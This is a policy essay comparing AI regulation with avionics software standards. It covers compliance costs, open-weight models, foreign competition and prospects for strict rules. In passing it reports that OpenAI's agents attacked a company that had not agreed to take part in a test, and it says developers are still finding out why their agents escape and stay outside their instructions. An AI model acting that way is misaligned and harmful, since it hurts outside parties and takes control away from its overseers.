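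The cost of compliance is small beside the cost of competing at all, which is a reason to doubt that all this is an attempt to keep out competitors. A newcomer would have to build the safety teams, legal staff and relationships with outside evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI already have. But the Indian Express cites a New York Times tally in which Anthropic's agreements for computing power, chips and data centres come to as much as $807 billion over the coming decade. The $60 million a year that the previous section assumed for compliance would come to $600 million over the same period, less than 0.1% of that total.

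Laws can also exempt small companies. California's frontier AI law places its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. EU fines can instead fall harder on small developers, because the maximum is 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €50 million could therefore be fined up to 30% of it. The Commission does not have to impose the maximum, but a cautious start-up would plan for it.

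Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, have a stronger objection. Once a company has published a model's weights, it can't monitor every copy, correct a fault in all of them or take the model back. A rule that required monitoring and withdrawal could therefore make it impossible to publish a highly capable open-weight model. It would suit OpenAI and Anthropic, which run their best models on computers they control. Such a rule looks like the kind of privilege Stigler found in American truck limits. Unlike those limits, it has an obvious safety purpose, because nobody can recall a dangerous model that thousands of people have copied. The EU's product directive avoids part of the conflict by exempting free and open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity.

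The companies have other reasons to want a common rule. OpenAI faces lawsuits from several states, and a single national rule might protect it from inconsistent demands, which avionics companies complained about in the 1999 survey. According to thezvi, Anthropic told investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it automates AI research, so it cannot safely slow down while they speed up. A rule that applied to all of them would solve that problem whether or not it kept out newcomers.

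Amodei's capability thresholds are evidence against the idea that leading AI companies support regulation to keep out new competitors, because those companies would reach the thresholds first. The thresholds could still help them later, if a newcomer had to stop at one that Anthropic had already passed. The companies' lobbying is better explained by a wish to bind their current rivals than by a wish to exclude small firms.

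### Which differences from avionics matter most

Approval delays affect AI developers more because they replace their products sooner. Suppose a manufacturer sells an airliner for 20 years and a developer sells a model for six months. A three-month approval would take up about 1% of the airliner's time on sale and half of the model's. Standards also take a long time to revise. The committee that revised DO-178B took seven years, and an AI developer might release dozens of models in that time. But a standard can set rules for how a company works instead of naming particular tests. DO-178C does this, and it kept much of DO-178B after 20 years. Authorities could also approve a developer's test environments and monitoring once and then inspect them regularly, instead of examining every model from the beginning.

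Foreign rivals are a bigger obstacle. Chinese aircraft makers would not gain US sales by skipping DO-178C, because the FAA would refuse their aircraft. The EU can likewise refuse AI models sold in Europe, but it can't control what a company trains elsewhere, and governments want the most capable AI for military and economic power as well as for sale. Amodei rejects a complete halt to AI development partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Trump treats AI as vital to the national interest. A government may therefore see a strict rule at home as helping its rivals, which was never a strong argument against testing airliner software.

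The pressures that need no government depend most on whether the people harmed are customers. An airliner crash kills paying passengers. OpenAI's agents attacked a company that had not agreed to take part in the test, and OpenAI's customers lost nothing. Like refineries, AI developers can harm people who are not their customers, but they have fewer legal duties. Reputation is therefore unlikely to improve safety in AI as Perrow thought it did in aviation, unless agents begin to harm developers' customers on a large scale.

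### Whether strict standards will follow

People who expect strict standards can argue that much of what is needed to impose them already exists. The EU can remove a model from its market, California is asking a court to impose specific safeguards, and the head of one leading developer wants mandatory testing. Avionics companies preferred a written rule to unpredictable demands from officials, and AI developers now face such demands from the Commission, the FTC and several states. Public opinion favours control, and another serious incident could turn a voluntary accord into a law.

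The more recent evidence supports those who doubt it. Five months after the Hugging Face attack, no authority had announced a fine or ordered a model off the market. The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. American car makers sold vehicles with computer-controlled engines for about 30 years, under constant threat of lawsuits, before they had a comprehensive common standard. DO-178 could also describe what competent teams already did, whereas AI developers are still discovering why their agents escape.

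A general duty to test models and report incidents seems likely to spread, because it doesn't require agreement on how safe a model must be. A standard as detailed as DO-178C is much less likely in the next few years. Regulators would first have to decide what evidence is good enough, and no developer can yet show that its most capable agents will stay within their instructions.
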